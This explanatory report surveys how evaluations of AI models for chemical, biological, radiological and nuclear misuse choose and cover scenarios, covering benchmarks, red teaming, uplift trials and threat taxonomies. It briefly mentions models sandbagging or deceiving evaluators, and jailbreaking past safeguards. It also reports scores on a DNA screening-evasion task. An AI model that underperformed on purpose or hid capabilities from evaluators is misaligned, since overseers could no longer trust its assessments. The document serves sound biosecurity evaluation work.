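# Scenario coverage in evaluations of AI models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse

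## What dual-use capability evaluations are and what they are asked to cover

Dual-use capability evaluations test whether an AI model can do things that serve legitimate work but could also serve an attack. For example, a model that finds the fault in a failed laboratory protocol helps a vaccine researcher, but might also help someone trying to make a weapon. Evaluators want to know how much a model would help someone make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons or the materials for them. AI developers run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and outside research groups run them too. None of them can test every combination of weapon and kind of attacker, so each evaluation covers only part of the range of possible misuse.

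### Why developers test

General-purpose AI models can explain technical procedures, troubleshoot laboratory work and gather scattered public information, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). One study it cites found that OpenAI's 2025 model o3 beat 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. Experts disagree about how much these abilities raise the risk of an attack, because building a weapon also requires equipment, regulated materials and practical work. With that question unsettled, several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

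The tests matter because developers have tied decisions to them. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*). Most of the resulting policies rest on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes these policies as nested if-then commitments and counts twelve developers that had published one by April 2026. Nearly all of the policies set thresholds for CBRN capabilities. Developers also revise their thresholds; Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), for example, changed the one for novel chemical and biological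 weapons in version 3.3, released in May 2026.

Two decisions show how capability thresholds work in practice. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the safety document for a 2025 product, defines "High" biological capability as the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the product could do this but switched on the safeguards as a precaution. In 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 met its CB-1 threshold, which is meaningful help to someone with a basic technical background in making a known weapon. It judged "with some uncertainty" that the model fell short of CB-2, which concerns replacing the rare experts needed for a novel weapon. Anthropic limited direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted users and released a related model, Claude Fable 5.1, with biological safeguards.

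If an evaluation underestimates a model's capabilities, the developer may release it with weaker safeguards than its own policy requires. A company that hosts its model can correct the mistake later, but Zhang points out that the developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may download, cannot recall it or monitor its use.

### Three ways of testing

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a scoring rule, that evaluators run on many models. A program, or sometimes an expert, grades the answers, and the scores allow comparison between models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, stresses that benchmarks are easy to repeat. LAB-Bench, a test of general biology research skills, has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322, which PhD-level virologists wrote to test practical know-how. Writing the questions takes experts'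 time, but each run after that is cheap. Raman and colleagues call benchmarks quick and cost-effective but inaccurate. They favour running open benchmarks first and bringing in experts only if the score suggests high dual-use potential. That order saves money, but if the benchmark omits a weapon type, a low score gives no information about that type, and the developer may never commission the deeper test that would provide it.

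Red teaming is open-ended testing in which experts probe a model as an adversary might. They choose their own questions and adapt them to the model's answers, so they can find dangers that no one had written into a question set. The result is usually expert judgement, given as ratings or a written account. Red teaming costs more than a benchmark because it takes specialists' time, but it can go deeper because the specialists may work with sensitive details that a public test must leave out. Zhang notes that results depend on who the testers are and what resources they have. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) objects that red teaming tends to end once the model produces harmful content, and that write-ups rarely include a measure of what the same people could have done with an ordinary web search.

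An uplift trial supplies that comparison. Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than with other tools. To measure it, researchers give one group the model and another group only the other tools. Both groups attempt the same task, which may be a written plan or real laboratory work. Graders score the results, and the difference between the groups is the estimated uplift. Bengio and colleagues report that such trials are rare and expensive, and national security laws and weapons treaties restrict what researchers may ask participants to do. Many trials therefore use harmless substitutes, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. Trials also vary widely in size. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a trial with 527 red teams and 67 subject-matter experts, and cites earlier studies that include one with 15 teams and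 a laboratory pilot with ten people. Adding a scenario to a trial requires more participants or more of their time, unlike adding a question to a benchmark, which costs little.

The estimate also depends on what the comparison group has. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam with an existing model, Kimi K3, to find out what releasing Beam would add. Raman and colleagues accept such comparisons but warn against relying on them alone. If each release only has to be not much worse than the last, the total risk can rise substantially even though no single increase looks large.

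### Scenarios and scenario coverage

Whatever the method, the evaluator has to choose a scenario, which is a specific combination of weapon type or agent, threat actor, attack stage and kind of help from the model. For example, a novice working alone might plan a chemical attack with the model answering factual questions. If a state programme replaced the novice, it would be a different scenario. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* studies one scenario in depth, biological attack by individuals or very small groups, and describes it as a single narrow pathway. Other pathways, including misuse by states, need their own analysis.

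Threat-actor level means the skill and resources an attacker has before using the model, from novice to state programme. The same model helps attackers at different levels in different ways. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that lone actors mainly gain information and troubleshooting, and remain limited by their expertise and practical skill. State actors may gain less in relative terms because they start from a high level, but a modest gain could matter more when used by specialists with advanced facilities. The review therefore recommends that evaluators report uplift separately for each group of users, since a small effect on novices would be weak evidence about experts, and vice versa.

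Scenario coverage is the share of relevant scenarios that an evaluation tests, either directly or through a justified stand-in. Which scenarios are relevant depends on the threat model, an account of who might cause harm, by what route, and where an AI model's help would make a difference. Two teams with different threat models could therefore disagree about how much the same tests cover. Evaluators who use a stand-in, such as a harmless organism in place of a dangerous one, have to give a reason for thinking that the result carries over.

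The plainest published request for broad coverage comes from Raman and colleagues, who work at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. Thresholds mean something, they argue, only if a rigorous evaluation stands behind them. Their list of good practices opens with enough relevant scenarios, across CBRN agents and materials and across threat-actor levels, to "sufficiently sample the space of key scenarios". Next to this they ask for:

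- a diversity of assessment methods;
- large enough samples of participants;
- red-team access to versions of the model that do not need jailbreaking, that is, tricking the model past its safeguards;
- checks for situational awareness, deliberate underperformance and other deception that could lead evaluators to underestimate the model;
- freedom for red teams to enhance the model in ways an attacker foreseeably might, for instance by adding tools or training it further on specialist material.

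The recommendation doesn't specify how many scenarios to include, which ones are "key", or how an evaluator could tell that a set of scenarios was sufficient, although the same paper does put numbers on the thresholds themselves. The word "sample" also implies that there is a full list of scenarios to draw from, since statisticians normally start with a list of a population's members. But Raman and colleagues say elsewhere that a risk model containing every possible scenario is extremely difficult to develop, and they advise starting with a limited, defined number.

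Drawing on earlier work on risk thresholds, they propose compensating for narrow coverage with a stricter threshold. The fewer risk scenarios and types of harm an assessment considers, the stricter its threshold should be. This is sensible because it requires more caution from developers whose assessments are narrow, but how much stricter the threshold should be for each missing scenario remains an open question.

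### What a success shows and what a failure shows

Coverage matters partly because a model's failures are less informative than its successes. A single success shows that the model can help in some scenario. To show that it can help in none, evaluators would have to test every scenario at least as skilfully as an attacker would.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's capability but not an upper bound. If a model completes a task, evaluators know it can do at least that much. If it fails, another approach might still have worked. In their example from computer security, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a class of software flaws on one benchmark. After other researchers built a better set of tools around the same model, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and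 all of them when it could try repeatedly.

In that example, the method changed but the task stayed the same. Varying the scenario raises the same difficulty, since a model may fail at the tasks evaluators chose and succeed at one they never set. Barnett and Thiergart accept that results on a set of questions support predictions about similar questions. A model that answers 60% of the questions in a standardised test will probably do about as well on further questions of that kind. But attackers do not choose their tasks from the evaluators' questions. How far a failure generalises depends on how closely the untested scenarios resemble the tested ones, and evaluators must argue for that resemblance separately.

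Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluators could in principle assess misuse risk despite the missing upper bounds, because they need only find what human attackers could get out of a model. Evaluators may also have advantages over those attackers, such as access to a version without safety training. But they would have to identify every route an attacker could exploit, which in effect means complete coverage, a much higher bar than a sufficient sample. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but may not match a state. They also consider it extremely likely that present evaluations miss important routes or fail to bring out the model's full ability.

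A model that answers hard virology questions has shown only that it can answer them, and an attacker would still face the material obstacles. Bengio and colleagues find it unclear whether current biological and chemical evaluations overstate or understate the risk. The asymmetry between successes and failures concerns capability, which is only one part of risk, and it matters most for claims that a model falls below a threshold. In February 2026, according to Zhang, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would assist moderately resourced state programmes, even after extensive testing. Its later judgement that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 is also a negative finding. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, recommended that the company develop new CB-2 evaluations with third parties and expand the ones that people carry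 out.

### Other reasons why a test can read too low

Missing scenarios are one of several reasons an evaluation can underestimate a model's capabilities, and the others need different remedies. Weak prompting can leave a capability hidden, and Anthropic has admitted that some of its early evaluations lacked basic techniques such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. A safety-trained model may score lower because it refuses to answer, which is why Raman and colleagues want red teams to have a version that does not need jailbreaking. A model may also deliberately do worse in a test than it could, which is known as sandbagging and which Bengio and colleagues say researchers have observed in experiments. Finally, a study with too few participants may be unable to distinguish a real effect from chance. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological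 laboratory* (2025) reports that its pilot was too small for statistically significant results.

Fixing all of these problems can still leave a coverage gap. Evaluators might prompt a fully cooperative model expertly, recruit hundreds of participants, and still learn little about a weapon type that they left out. Reflection's trial had both a small sample and a narrow scope. It tested novices on one high-harm pathogen, and the company cautions that the result is not statistically significant and may not generalise to other biological threats. More participants would have helped with the small sample but not the narrow scope. Reflection dealt with the narrow scope by choosing the agent and actor that it expected to give the most convincing evidence to the widest audience. That is a reason to test this scenario first, but it leaves the others unmeasured.

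## How the range of threats is divided into scenarios that can be tested

Evaluators need a way to divide up the range of threats before they can choose scenarios or say which ones they have left out. Government bodies, an industry group and academic teams have published schemes for doing so. Between them, the schemes use five main dimensions: the type of weapon, the attacker, the stage of the attack, the kind of help the model gives and the tools the model can use.

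### The dimensions of a scenario

The broadest division is between chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each type includes many agents or materials, which most schemes group into classes. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a set of draft guidelines for developers from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, divides chemical and biological threats into three broad groups: known agents that spread from person to person, known agents that do not, and enhanced or novel agents.

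The same guidelines divide threat actors into states and non-state actors. Their three examples of non-state actors are an organised violent group with some funding, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise and few resources. Evaluators can rate each actor's scientific skill, time, access to materials and ability to use an AI model effectively. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting the results of chemical and biological tests, includes a sample threat model in which novices have at most an undergraduate degree in a scientific or technical subject and about $15,000 to spend. Readers can use such details to check whether the participants in an uplift trial resemble the attackers they are supposed to represent.

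The stage of the attack matters because a model may help with one step but not the next. The Frontier Model Forum lists six stages for biological weapons: ideation, design, acquisition, building, release and amplification of the effects. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents in biology, recommends that a benchmark's tasks correspond to individual steps on a path to harm. Evaluators could then combine the results to estimate whether a model could complete all the steps. If the benchmark omits a step, they have to make an assumption about it.

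Scenarios can be divided by the kind of help a model gives, usually by whether it gives more people access to a known threat or helps someone create a new one. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds follow this division. The U.S. AI Safety Institute also classifies help by the barrier that the model lowers. Technical barriers include a lack of laboratory skill, while operational barriers include shortages of money, equipment and staff. Motivational barriers include the belief that a weapon would be too difficult to make, which a model could weaken by making the work look manageable.

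Finally, a model may answer from memory alone or use web search, general software or specialised scientific programs. *ABC-Bench* recommends testing models as agents with tools because people now rarely use them any other way. A test without tools therefore doesn't cover the scenario most attackers would be in.

### How quickly the combinations multiply

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's lists alone produce 36 combinations of four categories of actor, three groups of agents and three kinds of barrier (4 × 3 × 3). A coarse version of all five dimensions produces 384 scenarios, from four weapon types, four actors, six stages, two kinds of help and two tool settings, with and without tools (4 × 4 × 6 × 2 × 2). If evaluators distinguish five agents or materials within each weapon type, the total rises to 1,920. Ten questions for each scenario would make 19,200 questions, about eight times as many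 as LAB-Bench has.

These totals overstate the work in two ways. Some combinations are implausible, since a lone novice with little money is unlikely to build a nuclear weapon. Others overlap because they depend on the same skill, so one test can provide evidence about several of them. The U.S. AI Safety Institute describes five ways in which a test task can relate to the misuse it represents:

- it closely matches the misuse;
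- it is a safe substitute that needs the same capabilities;
- it is one step of the misuse;
- it needs similar skills;
- it is clearly easier than the misuse, so that a model that fails it would probably fail at the misuse too.

Each of these can be a justified substitute for the real task, but the justification weakens as the resemblance decreases. The Institute warns that performance on one task may be unreliable evidence about performance on another, even when the two look related.

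### Threat profiles and the industry taxonomy

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's voluntary guidelines, NIST AI 800-1 (second public draft, January 2025), recommend that developers write a list of threat profiles before training a model. Each profile has four parts: the actor or actors, the chain of tasks needed to cause harm, the relevance of the model's capabilities to each task, and the harm that could result. One capability may need several profiles, because a criminal organisation and a state could use it differently. The guidelines also recommend that developers use real data, case studies or expert opinion to find gaps, and plan how to add profiles as new risks appear.

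For each profile on this list, the developer then estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, compared with what an attacker could do using existing tools. After testing the model, the developer records which tasks it used to evaluate each profile, which makes it easy to see any profile that has no tasks. The Institute also wants developers to document how they selected the profiles and judged them "to have adequate coverage", but it gives no rule for deciding what is adequate.

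An appendix on chemical and biological misuse suggests narrowing the list of scenarios to a representative set that spans different scales of harm. Developers can then rank these scenarios by severity, by how much the model adds to what attackers can already do, and by how likely it is to help them past a barrier. Companies need help from government agencies, which hold sensitive information about attackers and past incidents. Another appendix covers cyberattacks, but none covers radiological or nuclear misuse. The detailed profiles are meant mainly for models that may extend what malicious actors can do. For other models, the Institute says a simpler comparison with existing models will usually be enough.

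The Frontier Model Forum published its taxonomy in December 2024 to classify tests rather than threats, and it covers only biology. One of its two dimensions is the method: benchmark, red teaming or controlled study, a category that includes uplift trials. The other is the domain, meaning what the test measures:

- general scientific knowledge;
- scientific reasoning, such as interpreting figures or reviewing literature;
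- hazardous biological knowledge, which the Forum divides into the six stages listed above;
- automated processes, in which the model carries out steps itself.

Combining three methods with four domains gives a grid of 12 cells, or 27 if each stage of hazardous knowledge counts separately. The grid does not separate tests by actor or agent, so a test of novices and a test of trained virologists could fall in the same cell.

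The Forum's brief ends with a partial list of 18 public documents that describe or mention biological evaluations. Twelve involve benchmarks, six red teaming and six controlled studies, and some involve more than one method. The list gives each document's method but not its domain or stage, so readers cannot tell from it which stages lacked tests at the time. The Forum planned to map specific threat models onto the taxonomy next to find such gaps.

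### Building the Bacterial Biothreat Schema

In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed public account of how to divide up a single weapon class. They criticise earlier benchmarks as collections of unconnected questions that ignore differences between adversaries and omit the parts of an attack that are not strictly biological, such as choosing a target or avoiding the police. They propose a hierarchy in which broad categories of activity contain elements, elements contain tasks, and each task has a set of questions that an attacker might ask. They call the top two levels the Bacterial Biothreat Schema.

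The team drafted an outline from its own experience and earlier research, then asked ten biosecurity experts what was missing or wrong. The experts had worked at places such as the FBI's weapons of mass destruction directorate, the White House science office and Johns Hopkins University. During this review, the team concluded that attackers might return to earlier steps or take alternative routes, so it chose the word "schema" over the more usual "chain", which suggests a fixed order. The final version has nine categories and 27 elements.

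The same ten experts then listed the tasks an attacker would need to complete for each element. The team told them to include only tasks specific to biological weapons and to favour ones that would remain necessary for at least five years. Favouring lasting tasks keeps the list useful for longer, but it may have steered the experts away from routes that depend on very new technology. The experts labelled each task as essential or merely helpful, and as technical, operational or both. They also recorded whether it depended on the agent, the attacker's objective or the route taken, and estimated how much AI could help with it, from not at all to extensively. After merging duplicates, the team had 117 tasks.

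Fifteen people wrote the questions. Seven were experts, and eight were graduate students or similar participants with little or no technical background in biology, whom the team included to imitate attackers without much training. At least three people worked on every task, including at least one expert. Tasks estimated to have extensive potential for AI help went to five people, including at least two experts, although Ackerman and colleagues call these estimates "hardly a definitive judgment". Each writer aimed for roughly 5 to 15 questions per task. The questions had to be realistic, necessary for the task and independent of any particular bacterium.

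This produced 2,991 questions, of which the team kept 1,361. The researchers first removed questions that made no sense or that anyone could easily answer without AI, then merged those that were essentially the same. They also excluded questions about terrorism in general, which they thought belonged in a broader security benchmark. Some questions were so specific that they were already more like finished prompts, and the team set these aside for the next stage of the project.

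| Category | Elements | Tasks | Questions kept | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding on a biological weapon | 3 | 15 | 181 | 12.1 |
| Target selection | 2 | 7 | 91 | 13.0 |
| Agent selection | 2 | 8 | 133 | 16.6 |
| Acquisition | 5 | 24 | 279 | 11.6 |
| Production | 4 | 20 | 268 | 13.4 |
| Weaponisation | 3 | 10 | 113 | 11.3 |
| Delivery and execution | 4 | 15 | 171 | 11.4 |
| Attack enhancement | 1 | 5 | 30 | 6.0 |
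| Operational security | 3 | 13 | 95 | 7.3 |
| Total | 27 | 117 | 1,361 | 11.6 |

The team removed these questions because they were poor measuring tools. That makes sense for a benchmark, since a question that a search engine can answer cannot measure uplift. But the answers can still matter to an attacker, so the remaining 1,361 questions do not cover everything an attacker would need to know. Attack enhancement and operational security have the fewest questions per task, possibly because many of their questions applied to terrorism of any kind.

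Acquisition and production together account for 40% of the questions, mainly because the experts divided them into more tasks. This does not mean that they carry 40% of the risk, but averaging results over all the questions gives them the most weight.

### From questions to a tested benchmark

To turn the questions into a benchmark, Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, collected more than 7,000 candidate prompts. People wrote some of them through a website, and the rest came from red-team exercises and existing benchmarks. The team linked the candidates to the schema, removed duplicates, checked their quality and kept only prompts that could reveal uplift. The remaining 1,010 prompts make up the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark.

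A prompt counted as able to reveal uplift if ordinary search tools did not easily answer it. The information might not be online, for example, or it might take hours to find, need further analysis or lead searchers to a wrong answer. This test is easier to run than the comparison group in an uplift trial, which it replaces. It shows that a search is difficult, but does not measure how much better a person would do with the model's answer.

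The prompts are open-ended, so people have to grade the responses. One version of the benchmark has a placeholder for the name of the bacterium, which lets evaluators change the bacterium while keeping the task the same. They can cover more bacteria without writing new prompts, but there are more responses to grade.

In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tried the benchmark on one openly available model, which they do not name. They took steps to keep refusals low to get more answers to assess, and the model refused about 8.1% of the prompts. Fifteen experts each rated 200 to 400 responses for accuracy, completeness, novelty, danger to the public and the likelihood that a user would accept the answer. The team combined the ratings into a risk score with two thresholds, a lower one for cautious users and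 a higher one for users who tolerate more risk.

About 10.1% of the answers passed the lower threshold and 1.6% passed the higher one. The answers were usually accurate, averaging 7.3 out of 10, but less complete, averaging 4.8. The average danger rating was 3.4. The team judged the model's biosecurity risk to be relatively low, though they were concerned that it rarely refused.

They also concluded that risk was similar across the nine categories, and advised the developer to apply safeguards to all of them. The evidence for this is uneven, as the share of answers above the lower threshold ranged from 3.4% for operational security to 19.4% for target selection. Judging by the published percentages, the experts rated only about 29 answers on operational security and 18 on attack enhancement, with one above the threshold in each category, so one more would have doubled the rate. Even with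 1,010 prompts, the benchmark gives only a rough estimate for its smallest categories, and dividing the results further by bacterium or actor would leave even fewer answers in each group.

Two of the pilot's overall figures do not match its category figures. Ackerman and colleagues report 942 prompt-and-response pairs, with 124 above the lower threshold, which would be 13%. The category percentages instead imply 1,228 rated answers, which would make the share 10.1%. The team probably pooled two runs in which the same prompt could appear with different bacteria. A looser measure counts an answer as risky if it is either dangerous or both accurate and complete. It gives a rate of 47.6% overall but between 76% and 94% in every category, which is inconsistent because an overall rate cannot be lower than the rate in every category. The category figures are close to those for accuracy alone, so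 the team may have applied the rule differently there.

### A map drawn from treaties and regulations

*DRYLAB-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines eight categories of risk based on official documents instead of asking experts to describe an attack. The documents are the Biological Weapons Convention, guidance from the World Health Organization, two US executive orders and the European Union's AI Act. The benchmark tests whether a model can choose harmful changes to proteins. Two computational biologists drafted the scenarios with help from language models, and another expert checked them.

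The final set from Wang and colleagues has 30 scenarios. Immune evasion and drug resistance have six each, cancer-related changes have five, and infectivity and metabolism have four each. Protein toxicity and environmental tolerance have two each, and agriculture and ecology share one. The team kept a scenario only if public databases already held laboratory measurements for scoring the model's answers. This makes scoring objective and avoids making anything dangerous, but it also limits coverage to what other researchers happened to measure. The set covers all eight categories, but it tests agricultural and ecological risk with only that one scenario.

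Ackerman and colleagues divide the range of threats by what an attacker has to do, while Wang and colleagues divide it by the harmful property that a design might produce. In the bacterial schema, modifying the agent is one optional element out of 27. Most of the DRYLAB-Bench scenarios would fall under that element if the schema covered other organisms. DRYLAB-Bench therefore examines in depth a step that the schema treats briefly, and it includes viruses, which the schema leaves out. But it has no tasks on acquiring materials, production or delivery. A developer whose model scores well on one benchmark could still know little about the dangers covered by the other.

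Regulators can trace categories based on treaties and regulations to an agreed text. But these categories reflect the harms that officials recognised when they wrote those texts. An expert panel can add newer concerns sooner, although its choices depend more on who sits on it.

DRYLAB-Bench also shows why a scenario should specify the model's tools. Wang and colleagues tested 15 models on the same tasks, first without tools and then with six biological analysis tools and up to four rounds of revision. The average risk score rose from 0.359 to 0.475 standard deviations above the average variant in the laboratory data. The share of designs in the most hazardous tenth rose from 21.4% to 23.5%, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Some models gained much more than others, and two did slightly worse. Results from a version with extra rounds but no tools were too noisy to show how much of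 the gain came from the tools. Even so, a developer that tested only the version without tools would have underestimated several models.

### What a map makes visible and what it leaves out

A map like the bacterial schema lets evaluators count the tasks they have tested. If a benchmark has no prompts for a task, they can add some or explain the omission. They can also trace a worrying answer to its task and category, which shows the developer where safeguards might help. When technology changes one route to a weapon, they can revise just the affected tasks. Other researchers can criticise the structure, although Ackerman and colleagues restrict the full task list to vetted users.

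The schema covers only bacteria. Its developers expect to extend the approach to viruses and other biological threats, but chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons would need separate schemas with different tasks and experts. The benchmark also leaves out models connected to automated laboratories and specialised AI systems for designing proteins or viral vectors, and its treatment of models that act as agents is limited. DRYLAB-Bench covers a small part of this last area, but no one has combined the two benchmarks into a single scheme.

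The pilot also does not show whether the model would help a novice more than a trained scientist. The team involved people without biological training so that the questions would reflect different levels of skill, but it reported the results by category and by the reason for including each prompt. *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026), which proposes another framework for biological AI agents, calls the Ackerman team's approach "primarily task-centric" and objects that it has no explicit scale for how serious misuse becomes as it escalates, and no model of misuse over its whole life cycle. If a model helps with ten tasks on a list, evaluators may still not know whether those ten bring an attacker close to a weapon.

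The hardest limitation to fix is that the list may be incomplete. As far as Ackerman and colleagues know, no one involved in the project has planned or carried out a biological attack, so the experts had to reason from past cases and their own knowledge. They think this gives them a broader view than most attackers have, but they accept Barnett and Thiergart's point that an attacker may find a route no one foresaw. Evaluators can calculate what share of the 117 tasks they have tested, but not what share of all possible routes those tasks represent. Ackerman and colleagues therefore recommend using benchmarks together with red teaming, which is not tied to a list.

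## Which weapon types and agents the tests cover

Public tests cover biological weapons in much more depth than chemical weapons, and they barely cover radiological and nuclear ones. The biological tests focus mainly on viruses. The latest system cards, the safety documents developers publish with new models, show the same imbalance.

Li and colleagues published the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark in 2024 to measure hazardous knowledge in AI models and test ways of removing it. WMDP has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, with 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity. Despite its name, it has none on radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers have since written harder and more varied biology tests, but the 408 chemistry questions remain in use. Reflection used them in 2026 to assess its open-weight model Beam, alongside seven newer biology test sets.

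### Biological weapons

Reflection ran each of the seven biology sets three times on Beam and on 12 other open models. The table gives each set's size and Beam's score on it, with the chemistry set for comparison.

| Test set | What it tests | Items | Beam's score | Reference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory knowledge | 200 | 48.5% | 33% (experts) |
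| World-Class Biology | Advanced research problems | 96 | 37.9% | 14% (experts) |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | Practical virology | 107 | 52% | 21.1% (experts) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with human pathogens | 100 | 61% | 31% (experts) |
| ABC-Bench, Fragment Design | Designing DNA pieces for assembly | 10 | 82.1% | none given |
| ABC-Bench, Screening Evasion | Getting past checks on DNA orders | 10 | 27.9% | none given |
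| BioTIER | Refusing dangerous requests, answering harmless ones | 542 | 64.6% of dangerous requests refused | none given |
| WMDP, chemistry questions | Knowledge related to chemical weapons | 408 | 62.4% | 25% (guessing) |

The biology sets contain 1,065 items. The 542 in BioTIER test whether Beam is willing to help, and the remaining 503 questions and 20 agent tasks test what it can do. The current version of the virology set has 279 questions, but Reflection left out the 172 that require images.

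Beam ranked first of the 13 models on human pathogens, tied for third on virology, and ranked eighth on both sets of general biology and eleventh on both agent tasks. Its first place means little because five models scored within one percentage point of each other, and each agent task used only ten DNA sequences, so those rankings are rough. Even so, a developer that ran only the pathogen test would have formed a different impression of Beam from one that ran only the agent tasks.

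The seven sets cover some classes of biological agent better than others. One covers only viruses. Another covers human pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use as weapons, and the examples Reflection gives are all viruses. The two general sets are not tied to any class of agent. None of the seven is devoted to bacteria, toxins, or diseases of crops and livestock. The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark would cover bacteria, but it is not in the suite. Many laboratory skills carry over between organisms, so the general questions partly compensate for the missing classes, but less so where an agent needs specialised handling.

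The two agent tasks come from *ABC-Bench*, published in June 2026 by researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity group in Massachusetts, and a partner organisation. The benchmark also has a third task, in which the model writes code for a laboratory robot that joins pieces of DNA. Each task has up to ten variations. The team tested eight models ten times on each task and compared them with biologists who could program. The biologists averaged 33% on fragment design, 22% on screening evasion and 20% on the robot task. Every model that produced a usable score beat the median biologist, and two had perfect scores on the robot task.

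The biologists may have been at a disadvantage because they had to write code for jobs they would normally do with dedicated design software, and some lost marks through programming errors. Real experiments do support the robot task, however. In three laboratory runs, OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote scripts that assembled harmless DNA correctly each time, with a person loading the scripts and passing back error messages.

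Only four of the eight models have meaningful scores for screening evasion, because three refused every attempt and another refused more than 90%. The highest score was 78%, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

All three tasks in *ABC-Bench* concern obtaining and assembling DNA. Many biological attacks could involve that step, so the results are relevant to a wide range of agents, but only to a small part of any attack. *ABC-Bench* describes its coverage as "far from comprehensive" and says more tasks are in development. Its main concern is that a model can complete most of the current tasks by writing code. It also lists buying materials and analysing data as relevant capabilities, but the benchmark doesn't yet test them.

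OpenAI's testing is also concentrated on biology. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has one group of evaluations for the company's High biological threshold and another for its Critical threshold, followed by further tests for information. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, picks out three that were new to him:

- Bio-Probe asks the model to predict whether experiments will support particular hypotheses, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics.
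- EUREKA-Bench asks it to develop new computational methods for tasks such as predicting the stability of proteins, and grades both accuracy and novelty.
- An evaluation by the company Sequitur Research has it run several weeks of simulated laboratory work on three harmless organisms.

These tests extend coverage from knowledge of existing methods to the ability to do new research, which matters more for novel weapons than for known ones. Their results are harder to interpret, and OpenAI has not yet decided what score on the laboratory simulation would indicate a worrying level of help.

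OpenAI also invited two experts in pandemic science to test whether GPT-6.2 Astra would suggest ideas for biological threats. They used a version without safeguards and gave it short, open-ended prompts like those an attacker without specialist knowledge might write. They found the model weak at combining known concepts into creative or novel threats. The exercise still focused on pandemics because of the testers' expertise.

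SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an outside assessment of the same model, covers only biology. The model scored about 61% on the virology test, roughly three points more than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It also scored slightly higher on human pathogens but lower on both general biology sets. A version without safeguards scored 69.8% on an advanced form of the screening task, compared with 72.8% for the predecessor. SecureBio's virologists also questioned the model themselves.

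SecureBio developed all seven biology sets that Reflection used, and it used five of them in its own assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra. Sharing tests makes models from different companies easier to compare. But if SecureBio's tests leave out a class of agent, several developers may overlook it, and agreement between their results would not reveal the omission.

### Chemical weapons

Reflection's chemical assessment uses one benchmark, the WMDP chemistry questions. They cover the stages of an attack reasonably well, with eight topics that range from general knowledge and synthesis to procurement and deployment, but an average of 51 questions per topic is too few to test any of them in depth. Beam scored 62.4%, while the other models ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%. Reflection gives no expert score for comparison and reports no agent tasks or trial with participants for chemical weapons.

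The scoring method probably lowered the chemistry results. Reflection counted the letter from A to D to which each model assigned the highest probability as its answer, so the models did no reasoning, whereas on the biology questions they could reason for up to about 65,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Refusals cannot affect this method, but models that Reflection built or chose for their reasoning might have done better if they had been able to reason.

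Reflection concludes from this benchmark and an outside assessment that Beam's chemical knowledge "remains at the level of general, publicly available science". The benchmark alone cannot support that conclusion, because it excludes anything too sensitive to publish and so cannot show whether a model's knowledge goes further. The questions have also been public since 2024, so a model may have seen some of them in training.

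OpenAI treats biological and chemical capabilities as one category. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), the company rated both GPT-6.2 models High in that category. In the OpenAI card, however, the headings for the evaluations behind the High and Critical thresholds refer only to biological capabilities, though individual test sets may include chemical questions. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) similarly lists eight tests under "Biological and Chemical", but judging by their titles, all eight are biological, on subjects such as virology and protein function. OpenAI did test GPT-Rosalind-6 on medicinal chemistry, but as a beneficial capability.

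Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds cover both chemical and biological weapons, but a combined threshold can be broader than the tests behind it. In its system card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic said it ran no chemical evaluations of its own because it prioritized biological risks.

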